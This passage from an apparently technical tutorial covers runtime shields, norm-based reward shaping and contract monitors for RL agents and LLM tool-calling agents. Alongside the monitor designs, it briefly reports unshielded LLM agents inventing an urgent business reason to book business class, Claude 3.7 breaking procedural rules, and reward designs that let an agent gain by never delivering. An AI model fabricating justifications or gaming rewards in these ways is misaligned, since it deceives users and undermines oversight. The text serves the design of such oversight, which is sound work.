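In a later comparison based on 1,000 games, Hatschka and colleagues report that Pac-Man ate an average of 0.023 blue and 0.02 orange ghosts per game under the vegan rule with the same supervisor. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 100 games is only about 1%, so the two tests probably differed in some respect, such as the trained agent. With their own supervisor, which is based on answer set programming, Pac-Man ate slightly fewer (0.013 and 0.018), and the average time was 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. They also tested a rule that required Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost. The average score was slightly lower than under the vegan rule, partly because stopping takes time.

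The remaining breaches happen because the supervisor looks only one step ahead. Pac-Man can get trapped between two scared ghosts, where he has to eat one. He can also reach a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost is not yet scared when he chooses the move, so the rule doesn't apply until it is too late. Neufeld and colleagues used the violation reports to find four places in the maze where such breaches could happen, and added a rule against entering them. With this rule, shown in the last row of the table, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from about one in 100 games to none, and Pac-Man won fewer games. Both changes could easily be chance. A shield that worked backward from the breach would find such places without waiting for a violation, but unlike the supervisor, it needs a model of how the ghosts move.

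### Pushing towards unfinished duties

No finite delay violates a liveness rule such as "every request eventually leads to a delivery", so a shield that only removes unsafe actions will let the robot put off the detour at every step. A shield that always sent the robot on the detour immediately would satisfy the rule but not take the agent's preferences into account.

*Strategy templates* offer a middle course. A template consists of local conditions that any successful strategy can meet in its own way. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, use templates with three kinds of condition:

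- *unsafe* actions, which the agent must never take;
- *co-live* actions, which it must eventually stop taking;
- *live groups*, which are sets of actions attached to certain states. If the agent visits those states infinitely often, it must also take an action from the group infinitely often.

A program computes the template from a map of which states can follow which, without needing probabilities or rewards. The method covers all ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express.

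Their shield, called a STAR, then adjusts the probabilities with which a trained agent chooses its actions. Let μ(a) be the agent's probability for action a. The new value is

- 0, if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken a in this state), if a is co-live;
- μ(a) + γ · (number of visits since the agent last took an action from the group), if a belongs to a live group.

Here γ is an *enforcement parameter* that staff can change during the run. The shield sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then drops any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again.

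Suppose the corridor stays busy, and the agent waits at the depot with probability 0.9 and starts the detour with probability 0.1. "Start the detour" is in a live group, γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After the robot has waited k times, the probability of the detour is

(0.1 + 0.1k) / (1 + 0.1k).

The probability of leaving is 0.18 after one wait and 0.4 after five. After 170 waits, the probability of waiting falls to 0.05, so the shield no longer allows waiting and the robot must leave. With γ = 1, this happens after 17 waits. If the robot leaves sooner, the count restarts from zero.

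Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent satisfies the property from any state in which this is possible. They also prove that when γ and θ are small enough, the shield barely changes the probability of any finite history of a given length that can still be extended to satisfy the property. But a small γ causes a long delay, so a ranking or an ordinary shield suits S1 better, because S1 has a six-step deadline.

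Anand and colleagues tested the method in 383 random grid worlds between 5 × 5 and 13 × 13 cells. A robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep returning to a target region, and each run lasted 100,000 steps. In a connected grid, an agent that gives every action some probability will keep reaching the target by chance, so the useful measure is how often it does. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than a robot whose action probabilities had only been perturbed. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. They could not compare their shield with the most similar earlier ones because those tools were not accessible.

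In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield added the duty to land on the pad. Anand and colleagues provide recordings of this test but no success rates.

A STAR does not help the robot stranded at the ward with 3 units. Its guarantee covers only states from which the property can still be satisfied, and no strategy from the robot's current state satisfies both H1 and H2.

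## Training an agent under the check

When several permitted actions tie, the robot takes the one with the highest value Q(s, a). The agent learns these values by trial and error. Designers can bring the rules into this learning with a shield that blocks forbidden actions, a penalty that lowers the agent's score after a breach, or a monitor that adds reward for progress or compliance. Blocking prevents breaches from the first training step, whereas penalties and rewards take effect only after the agent has tried some actions.

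### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Blocking can also speed up learning. A policy network usually computes a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a(s)) / Σ_b exp(z_b(s)).

The scores for all states depend on the same network weights, so an update in one state changes the scores in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how this harms agents that train without a mask. Suppose the corridor is busy throughout early training. Each time the robot enters, it receives a penalty, and training lowers the score for "enter". The network represents the depot with a clear corridor in nearly the same way as the depot with a busy one, so the score falls for both. When the corridor clears, the robot rarely tries to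 enter, so it takes a long time to learn that entering is now the best choice.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for scores that are linear in fixed features. It holds if the forbidden action is always worse than some permitted action in the states visited so far, and if the features of the new state s* overlap with the features of those states. After T training steps,

π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n,

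where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push that has reached s*. With the robot's three actions and a push of 0.001 per step, the bound after 5,000 steps is e⁻⁵/3, or about 0.2%. The push is proportional to how much worse the forbidden action is, so a heavier penalty speeds up the suppression. A common remedy is to reward the agent for behaving randomly, but this has no direct effect on a state until the agent has visited it.

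The experiments used deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from 1/43, or 2.3%, to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. The final scores differed much less. The best network averaged 45.6 points with a mask and 43.9 without one, and in an easier version of the game the same network scored slightly higher without one (19.2 against 18.9). Suppression therefore mainly slows training, which matters most when a task depends on a rarely available action.

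### What to store when the shield replaces an action

With a post-shield, the agent may propose one action while the robot carries out another. Q-learning updates its estimate after each step with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The designers have to decide which action to enter as a. Suppose the corridor is busy, the agent proposes "enter", and the shield substitutes "wait". Let waiting be worth −3, and let all estimates start at 0.

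| Stored record | Estimate for "enter" | While the shield is on | If someone removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with the result of waiting | −3, the same as waiting | The agent proposes either | The robot may enter |
| Executed action only | Stays at 0 | The agent keeps proposing "enter" | The robot enters |
| Executed action, plus an extra record that gives "enter" a penalty of 10 | −10 | The agent proposes "wait" | The robot waits |

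The estimates should come from the executed action, because that action produced the reward and the next state. The extra record is useful if the agent may later have to run without the shield, or if frequent interventions are a nuisance. In a neural network, however, this penalty can suppress "enter" in states where H1 permits it.

The designers should also store the actions the shield permits in the next state, and take the maximum over those actions only. Otherwise the update may base the next state's value on an action the robot can never take there. A complete record therefore contains the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the reward, the next state and the actions permitted in the next state.

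Algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), need a further correction. Suppose the policy gives "enter" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and the detour 0.1, and the shield turns every "enter" into "wait". The robot then waits 90% of the time. If the algorithm still uses 0.3 as the probability of waiting, it will give those waits three times their proper weight. If a pre-shield instead removes "enter" before the agent chooses, the probabilities become 0.75 for "wait" and 0.25 for the detour, and the algorithm can use these directly.

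### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained with a mask may depend on it completely. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks, the average score in Craftax fell from between 30 and 46, depending on the network, to −0.9. In a simple dungeon corridor, every agent had scored at least 0.9 out of about 1, but the agents trained with masks fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 without them. Training had never changed the scores the network gave forbidden actions in the states where they were forbidden, so the network had not learned to keep those scores low.

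An agent that will run without a mask can learn to predict one. Zabounidis and colleagues added an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid, and trained these outputs on the true masks. They weighted each prediction error by how much it would change the policy, because most errors would not affect the agent's choice. With predicted masks, the best network scored 43.2, compared with 21.2 without this weighting. With the true masks it scored 48.8, compared with 45.6 for masking alone, so learning to predict validity also improved the policy.

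The 43.2 points do not improve on the 43.9 that the same network reached by training without masks from the start. The advantages are steadier training and predictions that engineers can inspect and correct. The predictor was about 99% accurate, which is enough for a game but not for H1. The hospital should keep the real shield running after training and use any learned substitute only to reduce the number of interventions.

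### Learning a safety limit instead of a penalty

When designers have no model to build a shield from, they usually either penalise each unsafe step or end the run at the first one. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) compares both with a third approach. The agent learns the usual action values and a safety function, which predicts the lowest future robustness value of the safety rule. It then picks the highest-valued action among those whose predicted robustness is above 0. The safety function also depends on the state of the task automaton, so the safety rule can change as the task progresses.

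The tests used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, with five repetitions. Three tasks included a safety rule, such as reaching a goal without ever entering a forbidden region. On these tasks, the new method succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. A method that deducted 1,000 points for each unsafe step never exceeded 15%, although it reached 76% to 100% on the tasks without a safety rule. A method that ended the run instead never exceeded 4%, but it also failed on most of the other tasks, so this result is weak evidence against ending runs.

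When Manganaris and colleagues trained the safety function to predict a discounted sum of violations instead of the worst moment, success on the safety tasks fell from 75% to 5%. A network can learn to predict whether a trace ever becomes unsafe, which is a yes-or-no question, more easily than it can learn to predict a long sum. Even when the function predicts the worst moment, the agent has to enter forbidden regions during training to learn where they are, and the trained agent still failed in up to 40% of runs.

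Designers can guarantee an agent a minimum chance of meeting a deadline from the first training run if they know which transitions are possible and which are sufficiently likely, even if they don't know the exact probabilities. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) let an agent explore as long as a lower bound on its chance of meeting the deadline stays above a chosen level. Once the next step might take the bound below that level, the agent must head for the goal.

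Suppose the robot is 2 moves from the ward, each move succeeds with probability at least 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, and the required probability of arriving on time is 95%. With 4 steps left, the robot can use one to explore, because the chance of at least 2 successes in the remaining 3 steps is at least 97.2%. With 3 steps left, it can't explore, because the chance of succeeding in both remaining steps could be as low as 81%. A hospital could use this method to keep most deliveries on time during training while the agent looks for quieter or more efficient routes.

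### Rewards from a monitor

An agent learns little from a monitor that rewards it only when a formula becomes true. If the reward for "eventually delivered" is 1 on delivery and 0 before, an agent that has never reached the ward receives the same reward for every action. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, therefore let propositions take any value between 0 and 1. Formulas combine these values by minimum and maximum, as the robustness value does, except that "not" turns a value v into 1 − v. For example, closeness to the ward could be 0 at the depot, 0.5 in the corridor and 1 on delivery, so "eventually close" gives a reward of 0.5 once the robot has entered the corridor.

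Their monitor stores these running values in registers and, at every step, gives the agent a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight. The number of states in the monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, regardless of the other formulas. This prevents the agent from offsetting the violation with later rewards, but it also removes any incentive to behave well afterwards. A rule such as "if you take the detour, travel in quiet mode" could therefore have no effect if taking the detour has already broken a safety rule.

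Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. They used a separate measure of how much of its task each agent completed, averaged over training.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
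| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one in all 12 environments except Frozen Lake, but the hand-written reward did best in nine. Graded propositions help most when a simple measurement, such as the height of a pendulum, indicates progress. In small grid worlds like Frozen Lake, straight-line distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent into the wrong area, as it would draw the hospital robot to the wall nearest the ward. The measure of completion may favour graded monitors, because in one environment, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the measure was the average of the same two quantities that the monitor used.

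A specification can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. Suppose the robot must reach the ward and then return to the charger. Arriving with 3 units of charge satisfies the first part but may make the second impossible. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents a program that finds such problems in sampled runs. It can shrink a target region, add a forbidden area, insert a waypoint or look for another route. For the robot, it might replace "reach the ward" with "reach the ward with at least 5 units of charge". Every trace that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so the repair cannot weaken a rule.

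### Restraining bolts and the reward for delay

A restraining bolt also gives extra reward whenever the trace so far satisfies its formula. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the same bolt can work for agents with different abilities. In Breakout, they applied the rule about clearing columns from left to right to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to obey it, with different policies. The agent that could fire trained for 5 minutes on a wall of 4 × 6 bricks, and the paddle-only agent trained for an hour on a wall of 4 × 5. These time limits were chosen to be long enough for the agents to succeed, so they do not measure how quickly the agents learned.

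Rewarding compliance works less well for rules that hold by default. S2 holds at every step until the robot takes the detour, so the bolt would keep rewarding the robot for doing nothing. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and ends the run, each step without a detour earns 1, and runs last at most 30 steps. If the robot delivers through the corridor in 2 steps, it earns 12 points. If it waits at the depot until the run ends, it earns 30, so the best policy is never to deliver.

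Graded monitors have the same weakness. A robot that stops in the corridor collects 0.5 at each step, or about 15 points over 30 steps, but one that delivers promptly and ends the run collects only 1.5. The tests by De Giacomo and colleagues avoided the problem because each run ended as soon as the formula was satisfied.

The normative restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues instead subtracts a penalty from the reward each time a violation specification becomes true. (A *norm* is a rule about what ought to happen.) In the example, the reward is now 0 for waiting and 10 for delivering, so the agent no longer gains by delaying.

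Penalties can make an agent too cautious. If every useful route risks a breach and the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to stay at home, as the merchant did when its only rule was to avoid dangerous areas. The designers of the original bolts had to find the right size for each penalty by trial and error.

### One objective per norm

The ordered version, which Neufeld and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms, so the designers only have to supply the ranking. It treats each norm as a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for each breach, and the agent's ordinary task as another, with weight 1.

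1. The program combines the environment with the automata for all the norms into a product.
2. It computes the *convex hull* of the possible policies, which here means all policies that are optimal for some choice of positive weights. The algorithm, convex hull value iteration, works like ordinary value iteration but keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number.
3. From this set, it selects the policy that does best on the highest norm, using lower norms to break ties and the ordinary task last.
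4. A linear program then finds the weights with the smallest sum that make the selected policy beat every other policy in the set by a small margin.
5. The agent learns a value function Qᵢ for each norm and Q for the task, and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Σ wᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a).

Take the robot's choice between waiting and the detour, with S1 ranked above S2 and each corridor reading clear with probability 0.7. The detour breaks S2 once and, let us say, costs 1 extra point of ordinary reward. Waiting breaks S1 with probability 0.216. The detour is the better plan on the highest norm, so the weights must satisfy

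0.216 · w₁ > w₂ + 1.

With w₂ just above 0, w₁ must be slightly more than 4.6. If waiting made the parcel late only once in 1,000 trips, w₁ would have to exceed 1,000.

In the merchant game, the computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market before sunset and 57.5 for avoiding dangerous areas. The market norm has the smaller weight even though it ranks higher, because the weights are the smallest that produce the right behaviour given what else the merchant gains or loses. Before discounting, the penalty for crossing a dangerous area is at least 42 points larger than the penalty for missing the market once, so something else, such as income from trade, has to make up the difference. The weights therefore do not measure how important the norms are, and designers should not reuse them in another environment.

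Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the computed weights minimises the discounted number of breaches of the highest-ranked norm, then of the next one, and so on. If no two norms conflict, a single policy minimises the breaches of all of them.

Computing the two weights took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the convex hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. For the delivery robot, with 3 actions and 2,156 product states, that number has more than 1,000 digits. Many of these policies would never be optimal for any weights, but the method is still limited to small problems. Standard value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, which the later learning step does not.

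### Changing norms without retraining

Separate value functions make it possible to switch off a norm during a run by setting its weight to 0, and to restore it later. The program may have to solve the linear program again, but it does not have to recompute the convex hull, which takes a lot of computation.

In the test of this feature, a norm with a weight of 88.1 forbade the merchant from extracting wood from trees. After 15 steps, a permission with a weight of −88.1 took effect, cancelling the penalty if the merchant had no wood yet. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and took none from the later trees.

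This would let hospital staff suspend S2 during an emergency and restore it afterwards. However, the learned values predict what will happen if the agent takes an action now and then returns to its old policy, which still avoids the detour. Choosing actions with the new weights therefore does at least as well as the old policy, but it may miss plans that require several changed decisions in a row. Retraining would be justified if the hospital suspended a norm for months.

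### Norm learning with deep networks

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extend normative restraining bolts to problems too large for a table of values. They use PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q(s, a) with a neural network. The network receives the automaton states as additional inputs, and the reward includes the penalties. Any learning algorithm can use such a reward, so the designers need no special software.

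The test was a Pac-Man game with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and a maximum score of 1,795. Six sets of norms combine the following rules:

- *Vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *Vegetarian*: do not eat ghosts, except blue ones.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100.
- *Penalty*: after eating a ghost, stop for one move.

"Hungry" outranks the rules against eating ghosts and conflicts with the vegan rule, so the best an agent can do under both is to eat exactly one ghost.

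Computing the convex hull was infeasible, so the researchers searched for suitable penalties instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each combination, and tested every agent in 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about 5 hours on one processor core. At that length, a full search for one set of norms requires training 500 agents, which takes about 2,500 core hours, though the work can be split across many processors.

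After the search, they trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each in 10,000 games. The table shows the algorithm they had selected for each set.

| Norms | Algorithm | Breaches per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | – | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
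| Hungry and vegan | PPO | Hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | Hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | Hungry 0.033, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

Without norms, the DQN agents ate 3.7 ghosts per game and missed the "hungry" deadline in 65% of games. The vegan rule reduced the number of ghosts eaten by more than 99%. It also lowered the score by 621 points per game, but the uneaten ghosts would have been worth about 740 points, so the agents did not play worse in other respects. Under the conflicting rules, the PPO agents ate about one ghost per game, as they should.

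The learning algorithm made a large difference. With "hungry" and "vegan" together, DQN broke the higher norm in 41% of games, won only 18%, and scored 44 points. Learning from screen images worked for the vegan rule, with 0.001 breaches per game, but failed when "hungry" conflicted with another norm. The penalty for "hungry" comes long after the missed opportunity, and the agents did not learn to connect the two. S1 could cause the same problem, since the robot receives the penalty only after the deadline.

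With game features as input, even the best result for the vegan rule, achieved with PPO, was 0.005 breaches per game, or one ghost eaten every 200 games. That rate would be excellent for S2 but unacceptable for H1.

#### Relaxing strict priority

To pick the best penalties, the search needs a score for each trained agent. The score ζ consists of the average return as a share of the maximum, plus a compliance term for each norm:

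ζ = return / maximum return + Σ b^(rank of norm i) · (1 − breaches of i / maximum breaches of i).

Higher-ranked norms are more important, and b controls how much each rank counts. If b is large enough, the score reproduces strict priority. Neufeld and colleagues chose a smaller value, b = 10, so that a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

Suppose one trained robot is late on 2% of deliveries and takes the detour on 60% of trips, and another is late on 4% and takes the detour on 10%. If S1 has rank 2 and S2 has rank 1, the compliance terms for b = 10 add up to

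The total is 100 · 0.98 + 10 · 0.40 = 102 for the first robot and 100 · 0.96 + 10 · 0.90 = 105 for the second.

The second robot wins, as it would for any b below 25. Above 25, the search would select the first robot, which wakes patients on most trips but delivers two fewer parcels late in every hundred. The parameter b is therefore an exchange rate between neighbouring ranks, and the hospital should choose it as carefully as it would choose weights.

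In Pac-Man, the researchers varied b for the "hungry" and "vegetarian" rules. Raising b only marginally improved compliance with "hungry" and led to many more breaches of "vegetarian", the lower-priority rule. Relaxing the priority greatly improved compliance with "vegetarian" and led to slightly more breaches of "hungry". The researchers also trained new agents with an alternative set of penalties. With PPO, breaches of "hungry" rose from 0.048 to 0.068 per game and breaches of "vegetarian" fell from 0.40 to 0.34. With DQN, both fell, to 0.08 for "hungry" and 0.05 for "vegetarian". The penalties that had looked best in the search were therefore not the best for newly trained DQN agents, so a hospital should compare several good candidates before choosing one.

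### What learning cannot guarantee

A learning algorithm has a finite-sample guarantee, known as a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, if its designers can say in advance how many steps it needs to find, with a chosen confidence, a policy within a chosen distance of the best. Such guarantees are possible for ordinary discounted rewards, but not for LTL in general. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2022 that, in an unknown environment, they are possible only for LTL formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps.

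Even "eventually reach the goal" falls outside this class. Consider again the choice between reaching the goal at once with probability 0.5 and waiting for a chance ε at each step, but suppose ε is unknown. Waiting is better unless ε is exactly 0. Whatever number of trials N the designers fix, ε could be 1/(100N), and the agent would then have about a 99% chance of seeing no success in any of them. It could not tell this environment from one where ε is 0, and in one of the two its choice would make the probability of reaching the goal at least 0.5 lower than the better choice would.

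A deadline removes this problem. With 6 steps allowed, waiting almost never succeeds if ε is tiny, so an agent that mistakes ε for 0 loses almost nothing. S1 is learnable in this sense. H1, H2 and S2 are also learnable over a shift of fixed length, but not over an unlimited run, because a breach too rare to appear in the data could still be almost certain to happen eventually.

The guarantee returns if the designers know the smallest transition probability in the environment. If ε must be either 0 or at least 0.01, then 459 waiting steps without success rule out ε ≥ 0.01 with 99% confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that guesses this smallest probability in stages. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that it is 1/2ᵏ and gathers enough data that, if the assumption is correct, it finds a policy within 1/2ᵏ of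 the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

In the example with ε = 0.01, the guess is low enough from stage 7 on, since 1/128 is less than 0.01. The two actions differ by 0.5 in their chance of success, so a policy within 1/128 of the best must be the best one. The failure probabilities from stage 7 on add up to 1/64, so there is at least a 98.4% chance that all the policies from that stage on are optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only finitely many wrong policies, because the failure probabilities have a finite sum. The result extends to all of LTL, because optimising any LTL formula in an MDP reduces to reaching a suitable set of states.

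The agent cannot detect when it has reached the decisive stage, because that depends on unknown probabilities. A hospital that stops training after any given stage therefore has no guarantee that the robot's current policy is the best one, or even close to it.

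## Running the check on deployed agents

After training, the hospital can freeze the robot's policy, replace it, or let it keep learning on the ward. A worst-case shield needs no change in any of these cases, because its safe set depends only on the rules and the model of the environment. Other parts of the check depend on the policy. If a new policy visits different places at different times, the learned values that break ties and the estimates of future S1 and S2 breaches no longer apply, and conformal intervals calibrated on the old policy's data lose their guarantee. The hospital should redo all three whenever it replaces the policy, and regularly if the policy is still learning.

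### When the ward no longer matches the model

The shield's model can also go out of date. If an ageing battery occasionally loses 2 units in a step, the guarantee on H2 no longer holds, even though the robot may run for weeks without a breach. The shield can detect this by comparing each observed state with the next states that the model allows, and a single step that loses 2 units is enough to show that the model is wrong.

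The hospital then has to choose a new assumption and recompute the safe set. If any step can use 2 units, the robot needs 14 units to leave by the corridor, so with a 10-unit battery it can never leave the depot. If at most one step per round trip uses 2 units, the robot needs 8 units to leave by the corridor and 11 to leave by the detour, so it can deliver only when the corridor opens.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to language-model agents. These agents are large language models that act by writing *tool calls*, each of which names a function and its arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". In the paper's system, Soteria, every tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria halts the run, because proofs based on that tool's description can no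 longer be relied on.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates faults in the environment from faults in the agent. Its system, ContrAgent, represents each rule as a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For the robot, the assumption could be "each step uses at most 1 unit" and the guarantee H2. If the battery runs flat after a step that used 2 units, the report lists the assumption as violated, so staff know to inspect the battery before the policy.

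### Deciding in time

The robot's shield is a table with 528 states, and looking up an entry takes far less time than a 10-second step. A check that solves an optimisation problem during the run, or calls another model, may finish too late. The shield should therefore store one safe action for every state and execute it if no verdict arrives in time, since a fixed default such as "wait" is not safe in every state.

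An agent that books travel can usually wait for a verdict because waiting does not drain a battery, and symbolic checks are fast anyway. On a laptop, with around 40 to 65 contracts loaded, ContrAgent took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call on one set of customer-service tasks and 0.6 on another. The time does not grow with the length of the trace, because the program keeps only a rewritten formula for each rule. If it does not simplify that formula enough, it can report a violation late, as with G (p ∨ F false).

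### Keeping the monitor in step with the trace

A monitor must track what the robot did, which may differ from what the agent proposed. Suppose the agent proposes entering the corridor at time 3 and the shield substitutes "wait". If the program feeds the proposal into the automaton for H1, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there, even though the robot never entered. The program should therefore test the proposal on a copy of the monitor's state and update the real state only after the robot has acted.

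Soteria checks each tool call in two steps. It first adds the proposed call, without a result, to a temporary copy of the trace and tests the safety rules. After the tool has run, it adds the call and its result to the real trace and tests any rules that depend on the result. ContrAgent also keeps rejected calls out of its trace by removing them. In both systems, a call that the tool attempted but did not complete must not count as a success.

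After a restart, a monitor's state may no longer match the trace. The monitor for H1 restarts in "last occupied", which makes the robot wait at most one extra step. But the monitor for S1 restarts with no open request, so it no longer tracks the parcel that the ward is waiting for. A shield with a violation budget would restart with a full budget, so the limit on total risk would no longer hold. The program should save the monitor states and the remaining budget after every step.

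The facts a check relies on can also change before the action runs. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let their rules read a shop's database, for instance to confirm that an order belongs to the customer. They assume that no other process changes the data. If two agents work on the same orders, one could change an order after the other's call has been checked but before it runs.

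### What to log and when to stop

A useful log contains enough to repeat the check: the labels, the proposed and executed actions, the results, the verdicts, and the versions of the rules, the model and the policy. ContrAgent can run the same contracts over a recorded trace as over a live one. Xiao and colleagues did this for 4,464 customer-service conversations from a public benchmark. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but for every one of those tasks, at least one attempt broke a procedural rule.

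Almost all of Claude 3.7's successful conversations broke one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. If that rule is excluded from the check, the share of tasks that the agent completed four times without a breach rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A hospital that logged only the total number of breaches could not separate breaches of this rule from the others. Replay cannot show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal, because the recorded agent never received one.

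The robot should keep running after most log entries, such as a late delivery or a proposal refused by the shield, since a refusal means the shield is working as intended. A breach of H1 or H2, or a step that the model does not allow, is more serious because it means that a label, the model or the shield may be wrong. The robot should then accept no new requests and return to the depot if it can, because halting on the spot could block the corridor.

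Soteria similarly lets the agent try again after a refused call or a network error, but ends the run if a tool result contradicts the tool's description. In ContrAgent, each contract specifies its own response, which may be to block the call, redirect it to a safe alternative or refer it to a person.

### From motor commands to tool calls

Developers train many language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the methods for the robot apply to them with some changes. The trace is the sequence of tool calls and results. A shield cannot list every action because arguments such as names and dates can take unlimited values. Results may arrive as free text, and the rules usually come from a manual written for people. But the agent can read an explanation of why the shield refused a call.

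Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a shield designed for these conditions. Three of them also worked on the STAR shield, and MENTOR uses the same strategy templates. Their main example is an agent that books business trips under three rules:

- P1: check the distance before any booking.
- P2: do not book a flight for a distance below 500 km.
- P3: book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

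The first two rules concern the order of calls and their results, so MENTOR writes them in LTL over finite traces. It also needs a formula for the task itself, or an agent could comply by doing nothing:

- P1: ¬(train ∨ flight) W distance-checked
- P2: G (short-distance → G ¬flight)
- Task: F (train-booked ∨ flight-booked)

The operator W, "weak until", works like U but does not require the second event to happen. The propositions *train* and *flight* mean that the agent calls a booking tool, and *train-booked* and *flight-booked* mean that the tool has confirmed the booking. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

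P3 concerns an argument of the call. For each flight booking, it becomes

class = business → business-allowed,

where the history of the run determines whether *business-allowed* is true. A solver called Z3, which searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions, tests the proposed arguments. If they fail, it looks for values that would pass.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

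1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR refuses, cites P1 and suggests the exact call that checks the distance.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and MENTOR refuses for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so P2 does not rule out a flight.
4. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. A flight is now allowed, but the class breaks P3. MENTOR suggests the same call with economy class.
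5. The agent books economy, and the tool confirms the booking. The agent may now end the session.

MENTOR determines which calls are safe by turning the formulas into a game in which the agent picks a call and the environment picks the result. The strategy template marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it advances an unfinished duty. Ending the session also counts as a call, and is unsafe until the trip is booked. The agent can choose any safe call, including one that makes no progress.

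### A language model as labelling function

The robot's labelling function reads sensors, while MENTOR uses a second language model, the labeller, to read text. Before the first call, the labeller turns the user's request into a structured record with the route, the class and whether the user gave an urgent reason. After each free-text result, it picks at most one label, such as "at least 500 km", from a short fixed list, and everything after that step is deterministic.

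The record of the request is useful because agents sometimes invent facts. When the booking tool replied that business class required an urgent business need, unshielded agents often made one up. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user gave it.

With a poor labeller, a shielded agent can complete fewer tasks than it would without a shield. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs. In a domain about treating patients, two shielded agents, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, completed about 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but only 2% to 9% with small open-weight models that had no special training. Without a shield, the same agents completed at least 23% of tasks in all five runs, a stricter test. In a retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference. A 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels came close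 to GPT-4.1 in most tests.

### Advice in words and changes to probabilities

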